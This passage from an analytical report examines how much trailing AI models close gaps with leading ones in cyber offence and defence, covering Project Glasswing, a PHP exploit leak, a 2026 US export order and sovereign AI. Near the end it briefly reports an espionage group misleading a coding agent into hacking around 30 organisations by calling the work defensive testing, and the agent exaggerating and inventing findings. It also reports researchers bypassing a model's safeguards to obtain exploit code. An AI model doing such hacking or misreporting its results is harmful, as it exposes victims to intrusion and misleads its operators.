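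How much a weaker model helps an attacker therefore depends heavily on the number of possible targets. A criminal gang that wants money from any company can move on when one locks it out, and a 10% success rate across a thousand companies gives it a hundred break-ins. An intelligence service that wants one particular ministry's files has no other target to try, so it has much more reason to pay for the better model.

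### Teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dividing work among several agents improves the results, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their results. In the second, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated with each other, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. All the arrangements had matched computing budgets, so a team could not do better just by using more computation.

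Across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator had a success rate of 63%, compared with 35% for single agents. One agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Teams whose agents worked separately scored 17%, compared with 57% for single agents.

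One Minecraft task was to make a wall from a type of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages. Across the benchmarks, coordination made teams use between 58% and 515% more resources than a single agent.

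Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent could already solve about 45% of the tasks, because there was little left to gain and coordinating still took effort. Teams without a coordinator also let more mistakes through. By one measure of the extra work that errors caused, they multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. But final results differed much less, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

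These teams had at most four agents and used models from 2025. Later models may coordinate better, and developers now run much larger teams, so the 45% figure is unlikely to be a fixed limit. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that researchers still blame the disappointing results of larger teams on duplicated output, too little variety and growing coordination overhead. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project delays it further.

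On the financial benchmark, single agents running Google's models solved 28% of the tasks, and single agents running OpenAI's solved 46.5%. Teams with a coordinator solved 74% using Google's models and 79% using OpenAI's. Coordinated teams of the weaker models therefore far outperformed a single agent running the stronger ones. When both used teams, the stronger models still led, but their lead shrank from 18.5 points to 5.

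### Who can afford more

The leader can make repeated attempts too. If both sides get three runs, a model that succeeds 1 time in 10 has a 27% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds 7 times in 10 has a 97% chance. That gap is 70 percentage points, up from 60 with one run each. With thirty runs each, the chances are 96% and almost 100%. Extra inference therefore helps the follower catch up if one success is enough and both sides can make many attempts. It doesn't help much in a race to succeed first, because the stronger model needs between one and two runs on average and the weaker one needs ten.

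Ord expects the growth of inference spending to make open-weight models less important. If a model needs a great deal of inference to perform well, free weights are worth less to users because they still have to pay for the inference. Stolen weights are worth less too, since a thief who wanted to use a leading model as widely as its owner does would spend far more on running it than the owner spent on training it. Wealthier users also get better answers than poorer ones, which was not the case when everyone's subscription bought the same model.

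*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that extra inference shrinks the gap between open-weight and closed models, so criminals may use an open-weight model instead of trying to get past a closed model's safeguards.

These two arguments are mostly about different amounts of work. A gang that needs one working exploit can spend a thousand times the usual amount on it, and Ord accepts that a user could raise a model to a higher level this way for a few important tasks. A company that answers millions of customers a day can't do that for each of them. Ord calculates that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, its owner can run it on only 1% as many tasks at once. More inference can raise a follower's best result to the leader's level, but the follower can't produce many results that good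 unless it has enough chips.

This is also a problem for regulators who identify powerful models by their training compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. In Ord's example, a model trained with a tenth of that amount could perform like one trained with 10^27 operations if it used 10,000 times the usual inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among governance researchers that training thresholds are still useful as a first filter but not enough on their own.

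How much inference the world can supply is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The output depends mainly on how much text the model has to read. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are closer to the work of an agent on a long task.

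Even the lower figure far exceeds what one attacker needs. If a 100-million-token run has the same mix of reading and writing, those chips could handle about 650 runs every second. A gang that needs twelve runs, or even a thousand, is limited by its money and its target's patience, not by the world's supply of chips.

Work on a national scale, however, could run into a shortage of inference. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of inference grows 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though it regards its demand figures as highly uncertain. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. Good-enough models would then become more popular, but also more expensive to use in bulk as a substitute for something better.

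Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably had less than half. A follower with enough money could therefore rent a great deal of computing power. This may not last, because OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world total about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% and both kept up OpenAI's pace, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five.

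A shortage of chips makes this substitution harder for Chinese developers. Suppose a country has a third of its rival's computing power, and its model needs twelve runs to match one of the rival's. If each run takes the same amount of computing on both sides, the country can do only one thirty-sixth as many jobs to the same standard. It could do more if its model needed much less computing per run, which V4's very low price suggests is possible. But even an efficient model has to be able to do the job at least some of the time.

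## Claude Mythos Preview: what an exclusive head start bought defenders

However many times a follower can run its model, it has to wait until the model can do the job at all. Anthropic tried to use that wait to help defenders when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at hacking than its predecessors, on 7 April 2026. Instead of putting the model on sale, Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or run important software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws before attackers had anything similar. It called the scheme Project Glasswing.

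Anthropic widened access in stages. In late April the White House urged the company not to expand access, on national security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations. In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify.

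### What the software makers found and fixed

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives some of the most detailed figures. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws in its Firefox browser in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the April flaws, all of which Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with older methods.

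Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of defence. Two of the bugs Mozilla described had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years.

Mythos Preview was only partly responsible for the increase in fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* compares the 271 fixes with 22 in Firefox 148, which came from a search with Claude Opus 4.6. But after Anthropic sent its first reports in February, Mozilla built its own system for running many searches at once, testing each suspected flaw and discarding duplicates. It first used that system with Opus 4.6 and found many serious flaws, then switched to Mythos Preview. The twelvefold increase therefore reflects a better model, a better search system and much more searching. The repairs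 also required code from more than 100 people.

For the other partners, most of the figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were that severe. Anthropic gives no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

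It does give one for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 such projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that human reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
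| Flaws that reviewers agreed were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Flaws that maintainers had repaired | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 flaws to maintainers without reviewing them first, because the maintainers preferred that. The share repaired is smaller when flaws of every severity are counted. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes company totals showing that, as of the same day, 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects had been repaired, or about 6%.

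The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic withheld them because researchers usually give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, and most of the reports were still within that period. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Mozilla's figures don't depend on Anthropic's word. Timing only partly explains the low number of repairs. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

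Meanwhile, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a busy volunteer to fix it. The two counts cover different software and different kinds of flaw, but they suggest that having enough people to make repairs mattered more in those weeks than having the best model to find the flaws.

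### How far ahead was it?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model that could hack as well. Twenty-three days later, on 30 April, AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Axios, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of shorter tasks.

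That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested a newer one, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5's figure was now 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, attributes much of the argument about whether OpenAI had caught up to the existence of two versions. OpenAI had roughly matched the early version, but the Glasswing partners had the newer, stronger one.

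Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Seven months ahead of trend means that Anthropic had in April what steady progress would have produced in about November, not that it led a competitor by seven months. By the central estimates, the two models were about four months of ordinary progress apart, but the intervals overlap and the true gap could be much smaller.

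The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the organisations were also searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

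Two pieces of evidence support this. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. In curl, a widely used and exceptionally well-checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools the project already used.

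Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were dangerous. This mattered because the people who check reports also make the repairs, and Glasswing was short of them.

If this is right, Anthropic helped defenders more by keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers than by giving it to its partners. Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at building attacks that use a flaw. Attackers can't use a flaw until somebody builds such an attack, but defenders can repair it without building one, as Mozilla generally does.

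GPT-5.5 did not end the head start, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave a less restricted one only to defenders it had vetted. Attackers gained much more in August from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could build complete exploits. It was still less capable than Mythos Preview, but by then defenders had had about four months, less than the shortest wait Anthropic had expected.

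### Lag minus repair time

Suppose only the leader's model can find a certain flaw. The leader's customers are safe from it until an attacker gets a comparable model, which takes as long as the lag, L. In that time somebody must find the flaw (F), write and test a fix (R), and install the fix on every machine that has the flaw (I). The time to spare is

L − (F + R + I)

If this is positive, the attacker gets the new model too late to exploit the flaw. If it is negative, some machines are exposed for that long.

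Suppose the lag is six months, or 26 weeks, and two products each need six weeks of searching for flaws (all figures here are assumptions). The first product is a browser. Its maker writes a fix in two weeks and the browser updates itself within one more, so the whole process takes nine weeks, leaving 17 to spare. The second is a controller used in factories and power stations. Its maker needs 12 weeks to write the fix and test it for safety, so the fix is ready after 18 weeks. Owners apply it only when they replace the equipment, which they do at a steady rate over ten years, so they replace about 1.5% of the controllers in the remaining eight weeks.

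| Lag | Browser: time to spare | Controllers replaced before attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 weeks | none, because the fix isn't ready |
| 6 months | 17 weeks | 1.5% |
| 24 months | 95 weeks | 17% |

A longer lead makes little difference to either product, because the browser is safe with four months and most of the controllers are exposed even with two years. Extra months help most with software between these extremes, such as a company server whose owner installs updates after a few months of testing. A longer lead also gives Mozilla time to look for more flaws in the browser, since it doesn't believe it has found them all.

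The calculation leaves out that attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, which usually makes matters worse. They then don't need a model that can find the flaw and only have to work out an attack before people install the update. In July 2026 WordPress, the software behind many websites, published an emergency fix for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

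The lag therefore protects defenders while they find and fix flaws, which they can do in secret. It protects them while the fixes are being installed only as long as attackers can't turn a fix into an attack. Skilled people have long been able to turn fixes into attacks by hand, and by the autumn GLM-5.3 could too. Even a browser that updates itself within days can be vulnerable until the update is installed.

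### When both sides search harder

When attackers and defenders eventually have similar models, the outcome depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models how this balance changes in ground invasions and attacks on software as both sides invest more. In both cases, increasing both sides' investment from a low level helps the attacker at first, but past a certain point it helps the defender.

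A simplified version of the software case shows why. Say a program has n flaws, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds and repairs each with probability d. An attacker needs only one flaw that it has found and the defender has not repaired. Its chance of having one is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^n

With ten flaws, and both sides equally good at finding them, the results are:

| Chance of finding each flaw, for both sides | Attacker's chance if owners install every fix | Attacker's chance if the owner never installs fixes |
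|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 40% |
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | almost 100% |

When attacker and defender both search badly, the attacker often finds no usable flaw, but when both search fairly well, the attacker nearly always finds one that the defender missed. If both search extremely well, the defender has already repaired almost every flaw the attacker finds.

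In this model, defenders can use even a temporary head start to get past the middle of the transition, where the risk is highest. Attackers who reach 50% when defenders are also at 50% have a 94% chance of a usable flaw. That chance falls to 40% if defenders have already reached 90%.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the model in part. The 271 flaws found in Firefox in April show that many remained, although its 2025 record could have meant that few were left. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have found them too, so Firefox was evidently at a level where more searching by both sides would have helped attackers. Curl looks more like a program near the bottom of the table, where years of checking have left little for either side to find. However, the curl result would look the same if Mythos Preview were no better at finding flaws than earlier tools, and a future model might find flaws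 that all of them missed.

Other defences also matter, but the model doesn't include them. In Mozilla's logs, the AI repeatedly tried one route out of the browser's protective sandbox and failed, because engineers had earlier closed off the whole route instead of fixing its flaws one by one. A defender who does this doesn't need to find every flaw. But programmers keep adding code with new flaws, so the number of flaws isn't constant and a program can move back up the table.

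The biggest difference between the model and 2026 is in *d*, which combines finding a flaw with repairing it. AI found many more flaws, but repairs still depended on people, and only 75 of 530 flaws had been repaired. Until that changes, extra investment raises *a* faster than *d*, and software can stay in the dangerous middle for longer than Garfinkel and Dafoe's result suggests. AI that writes and tests fixes would help, but not if the software's owner never installs them. For that owner, the last column of the table gets worse and then stays bad, however good the defenders' models become.

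### PHP: the secret got out first

The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested what happens when defenders find a flaw first but can't finish the repairs in secret. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. On 21 October the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the language, released fixes for two critical flaws that could let attackers take control of web servers.

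An outside audit found one of the two PHP flaws in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). At the time, nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and PHP's security team couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, developed working attacks and reported the problem on 11 August. The flaw had become dangerous because someone could now exploit it, and Epoch AI found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped with Mythos Preview. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two flaws in their own audits. When several defenders find the same flaws within months, it is reasonable to expect that an attacker will find them too.

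Defenders had 71 days between Calif's report and the public release, which they used to write the fix and pass it privately to the biggest web hosting companies. Two days before the release, rumours spread on social media. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, but it was still packaging the fix. Then, according to the foundation, the software company Chainguard released its own copy of the fix early, so attackers could study it before most users could install it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

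Somebody may have known even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, two days before the rumours. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Amazon also saw some exploitation before the release, and suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

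The mass break-ins that many people expected did not follow. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports over 209,000 attempts from 414 internet addresses by 28 October. Only two succeeded, both from the same address and against decoy servers that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. Decoys can't show how many real websites were breached, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also found no mass attacks. Whittaker attributes this partly to the secrecy, which held long enough for the large hosts to update, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

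Defenders lost a few days of their ten weeks to the leak, and a worse one could have taken most of that time. L in the earlier formula should therefore be the shorter of the lag and the time until a leak. A rival needs months and a great deal of computing power to match a model, but can learn about a flaw from one careless message. Telling more organisations speeds up repairs but also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 organisations and 63% with 100.

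Even perfect secrecy would have left many sites exposed, because the foundation fixes only PHP 8.2 and later. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified as running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix. A two-year head start would have helped the owners of those systems no more than a 71-day one, unless they used the time to replace the software.

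## The June 2026 US order: eighteen days without the best models

Defenders also lose a head start if someone takes the model away. In June 2026 the US government cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic then had to cut off its American customers as well.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched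 both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5, and a group of US organisations that run critical infrastructure got that model back. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The Commerce Department imposed the order through an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. The firm calls this unprecedented, partly because the department had long advised companies that using software remotely on American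 servers was not an export.

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the government withdrew the best model over something people could do with many others.

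The trigger for the order is disputed, though. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. If so, the government was protecting a lead, and it would matter much less that weaker models could find the same flaws.

### What users lost

The companies that published incident notices mostly described small inconveniences. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) reports that people who chose Fable 5 in the software company's chat tool got an error message and could switch to another model manually. Notion, which makes office software, rated its disruption as minor and moved its customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026). Neither company published a comparison of how well the replacements worked.

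Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days. Two technology advisory firms, Forrester (in *Total Recall*) and Gartner (in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*), expected little immediate damage for that reason. Both wrote during the shutdown and gave no figures. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would test them much more severely. Gartner also warned that processes that depended on frontier-level ability might go back to people rather than to a weaker model.

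The best numbers come from the developer service OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, found that Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last week of June. Over the same period, the share of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 rose from zero to 6.7%, and the post concludes that it took Anthropic's customers. But Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, so it would have gained users anyway. Anthropic's total traffic also stayed above its level before Fable 5. It rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 5.95 trillion in launch week, and was still 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, when developers had only Anthropic's remaining models.

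Many businesses chose not to use Fable 5 even when it was available. Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* reports spending data from 70,000 companies, published in August. In that data, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. Since Fable 5 costs more per token, its share of usage was probably even smaller.

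Much less is known about governments. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it, according to Tom's Hardware. These were trials, which a hospital can postpone. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access, but also reports that ENISA was still negotiating for access days earlier. No government appears to have published what its staff used instead, or whether an older or open-weight model was good enough.

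The defenders in Project Glasswing probably had the most to lose, because their head start was temporary. In the earlier browser example, a four-month lag left eight weeks to spare. If the browser's maker loses 18 days of searching while attackers keep catching up, it has about five and a half weeks left. That is still enough for a browser, but a six-month interruption would have used up the whole lead.

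### Owning, renting and being refused

People often say a country "has" the best AI without asking whether it owns or rents the model. In June, renters were in a very different position from those who had a weaker model on their own machines.

| Position | Example in June 2026 | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the best model | Anthropic | The US government, which barred even Anthropic's foreign staff |
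| Rents the best model | A British hospital piloting Fable 5 | Anthropic or the US government |
| Rents an older model | Notion's customers on Opus 4.8 | Anthropic or the US government, which left it alone |
| Holds a copy of an open-weight model | Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 | Nobody abroad, though the holder's own government could ban its use |

Notion's customers fell back on a second rented American model, which the US government could have named in the same letter. Users lost the best model in June but kept access to American AI, and losing that would have been far worse for most of them. A second American supplier gives only partial protection. By 12 July, the software developer Willison (2026) judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to be in the same class as Fable 5. But OpenAI had restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a foreign customer who switched companies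 still depended on the US government.

### Can other countries own one?

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the country where a model is made can withdraw that access within days. Most other countries can't train a replacement, but they can still control where and how they run the models they can get.

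Their case against training is mainly about cost. They cite estimates that the hardware and energy for training a frontier model have cost 3.5 times more each year since 2020. Better algorithms pull the other way, halving the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or dividing it by 2.8 each year. A country that only wants to match last year's frontier would therefore pay about

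1 / (3.5 × 2.8) ≈ 1/10

of what a frontier model costs to train today. If the leader spends $1 billion, the follower spends about $100 million. To stay one year behind, however, it must spend 3.5 times as much the following year, and 3.5 times as much again the year after. This also leaves out failed experiments and assumes that the country has the necessary researchers. The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times that.

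Running models is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of national hardware for running open-weight or licensed models, for government and essential services, at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million. They recommend a strategy in layers, so that losing one source of AI reduces what a country can do without ending it:

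- Governments should negotiate for advance notice, published criteria and exemptions for allies.
- Important organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback.
- They should store the fallback's weights at home, with enough hardware to run them, and rehearse the switch.
- Small countries should share computing centres and train people who can test and operate models.
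- Everyone should keep fixing basic security failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which current AI attacks mostly exploit.

The hardware requirement in the third point is easy to overlook. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a ministry that has downloaded the weights but owns only a few servers doesn't really have a fallback.

Woodward and Rogoyski think a trailing model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which fixes to install first. They think it provides a basic level of security, but not enough against attackers who have a better model.

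One objection is that export controls on models are futile because open-weight models spread anyway, as encryption software did despite American controls in the 1990s. They answer that even a control that eventually fails can lock a country out for months or years while AI is improving quickly. Later events weaken this answer. A country that lost Mythos 5 in June and never got it back could have run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own hardware five months later, and that model did about as well in AISI's hacking tests. A five-month delay is serious for a defender, but it is far short of years.

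This depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights and on other governments allowing their use. In July there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advised Britain not to copy any such restriction. China could also keep its next generation of models to itself. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore prefer stored weights to a hosted service, though stored weights become outdated as attackers' models improve.

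Others object that AI's hacking ability may level off, in which case a trailing model would be good enough for longer. The paper says this would be welcome but advises against planning on it, because the best public models in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best ones 18 months earlier.

June may also have been an aberration. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Their best precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, and that risk led its European allies to pay for their own system, Galileo. The June order could have the same effect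 even if it wasn't aimed at Europe.

### A rival can rent too

A country without the best model may also use someone else's by deception. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group got the agent to cooperate by describing the work as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses and stealing passwords to sorting the stolen data, and people stepped in only at a few decision points.

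The group broke into a small number of its targets. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check its work. Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was. Still, the group chose an American model even though China had capable models of its own by then.

Restrictions by nationality are therefore likely to block honest users rather than malicious ones. A spy with a false account may keep the access that a British hospital loses by giving its real name. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that a country could lack the best models for its defence while its attackers still have them, or something close.

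But renting has a serious drawback for spies. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two political scientists whose work the paper draws on, argue that whoever controls the hub of a network can watch the traffic as well as block it. The group ran its campaign through a service that Anthropic could monitor, and Anthropic detected it. An open-weight model on the group's own computers would have been weaker, but Anthropic could not have watched it, so a model that is half a year behind may be the better choice for secret work.

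### What middle powers have done since

Several of the plans that politicians now present as answers to the order predate it. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission hopes for €422 billion of investment over a decade and wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that it hasn't settled how to pay for this. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in April. On 16 June the French prime minister cited the cutoff when he defended the domestic intelligence agency's move from the American company Palantir to the French company ChapsVision, according to Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France’s ChapsVision*. The agency had probably been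 planning the change before the order, because four days is very little time to choose a new supplier.

Europeans disagree about whether to build a frontier model. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) recommends that European countries put some of their public computing power into frontier research, and notes that Washington could still switch off American services hosted in French data centres. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost. Her advice suits a hospital or a tax office better than an agency that has to find software flaws before attackers do.

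Most national AI programmes, often called *sovereign AI*, have so far changed what their countries depend on without ending the dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner, usually American. The United Arab Emirates has its own open-weight Falcon models and plans an enormous computing campus, but it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. India has focused on models for Indian languages, which are useful whether or not they match the best models.

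Governments have also tried to negotiate better access to American models. Britain asked for an exemption during the shutdown, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that an unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. France brought up access for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit on 17 June, and the EU held its own talks with Washington. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's AISI reportedly didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its release either, although comparable American organisations did. Anthropic has not explained why. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release that month, so Britain's early access now seems to vary by company and model.

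## Political persuasion experiments: where a better model adds little

Losing access to the best model probably hurts a political campaign much less than it hurts a company searching its software for flaws. Researchers study AI persuasion by paying people to read a model's argument or discuss an issue with the model, then comparing their opinions with those of a control group. Most of these experiments measure agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, so a five-point effect means that people ended up five points closer to the model's side than the control group did.

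### Short messages: size helps until the text makes sense

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 24 models on 25,982 Americans. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, probably had more than 300 billion. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as border controls and voting rights for convicted felons. Each participant read at most one.

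For a model with N parameters, the average effect in points followed the curve

effect = a + 1.26 × ln N

where a is a constant. Every doubling of size adds about 0.9 points, whether it takes a model from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion or from 150 billion to 300 billion. The second doubling costs far more and gains no more.

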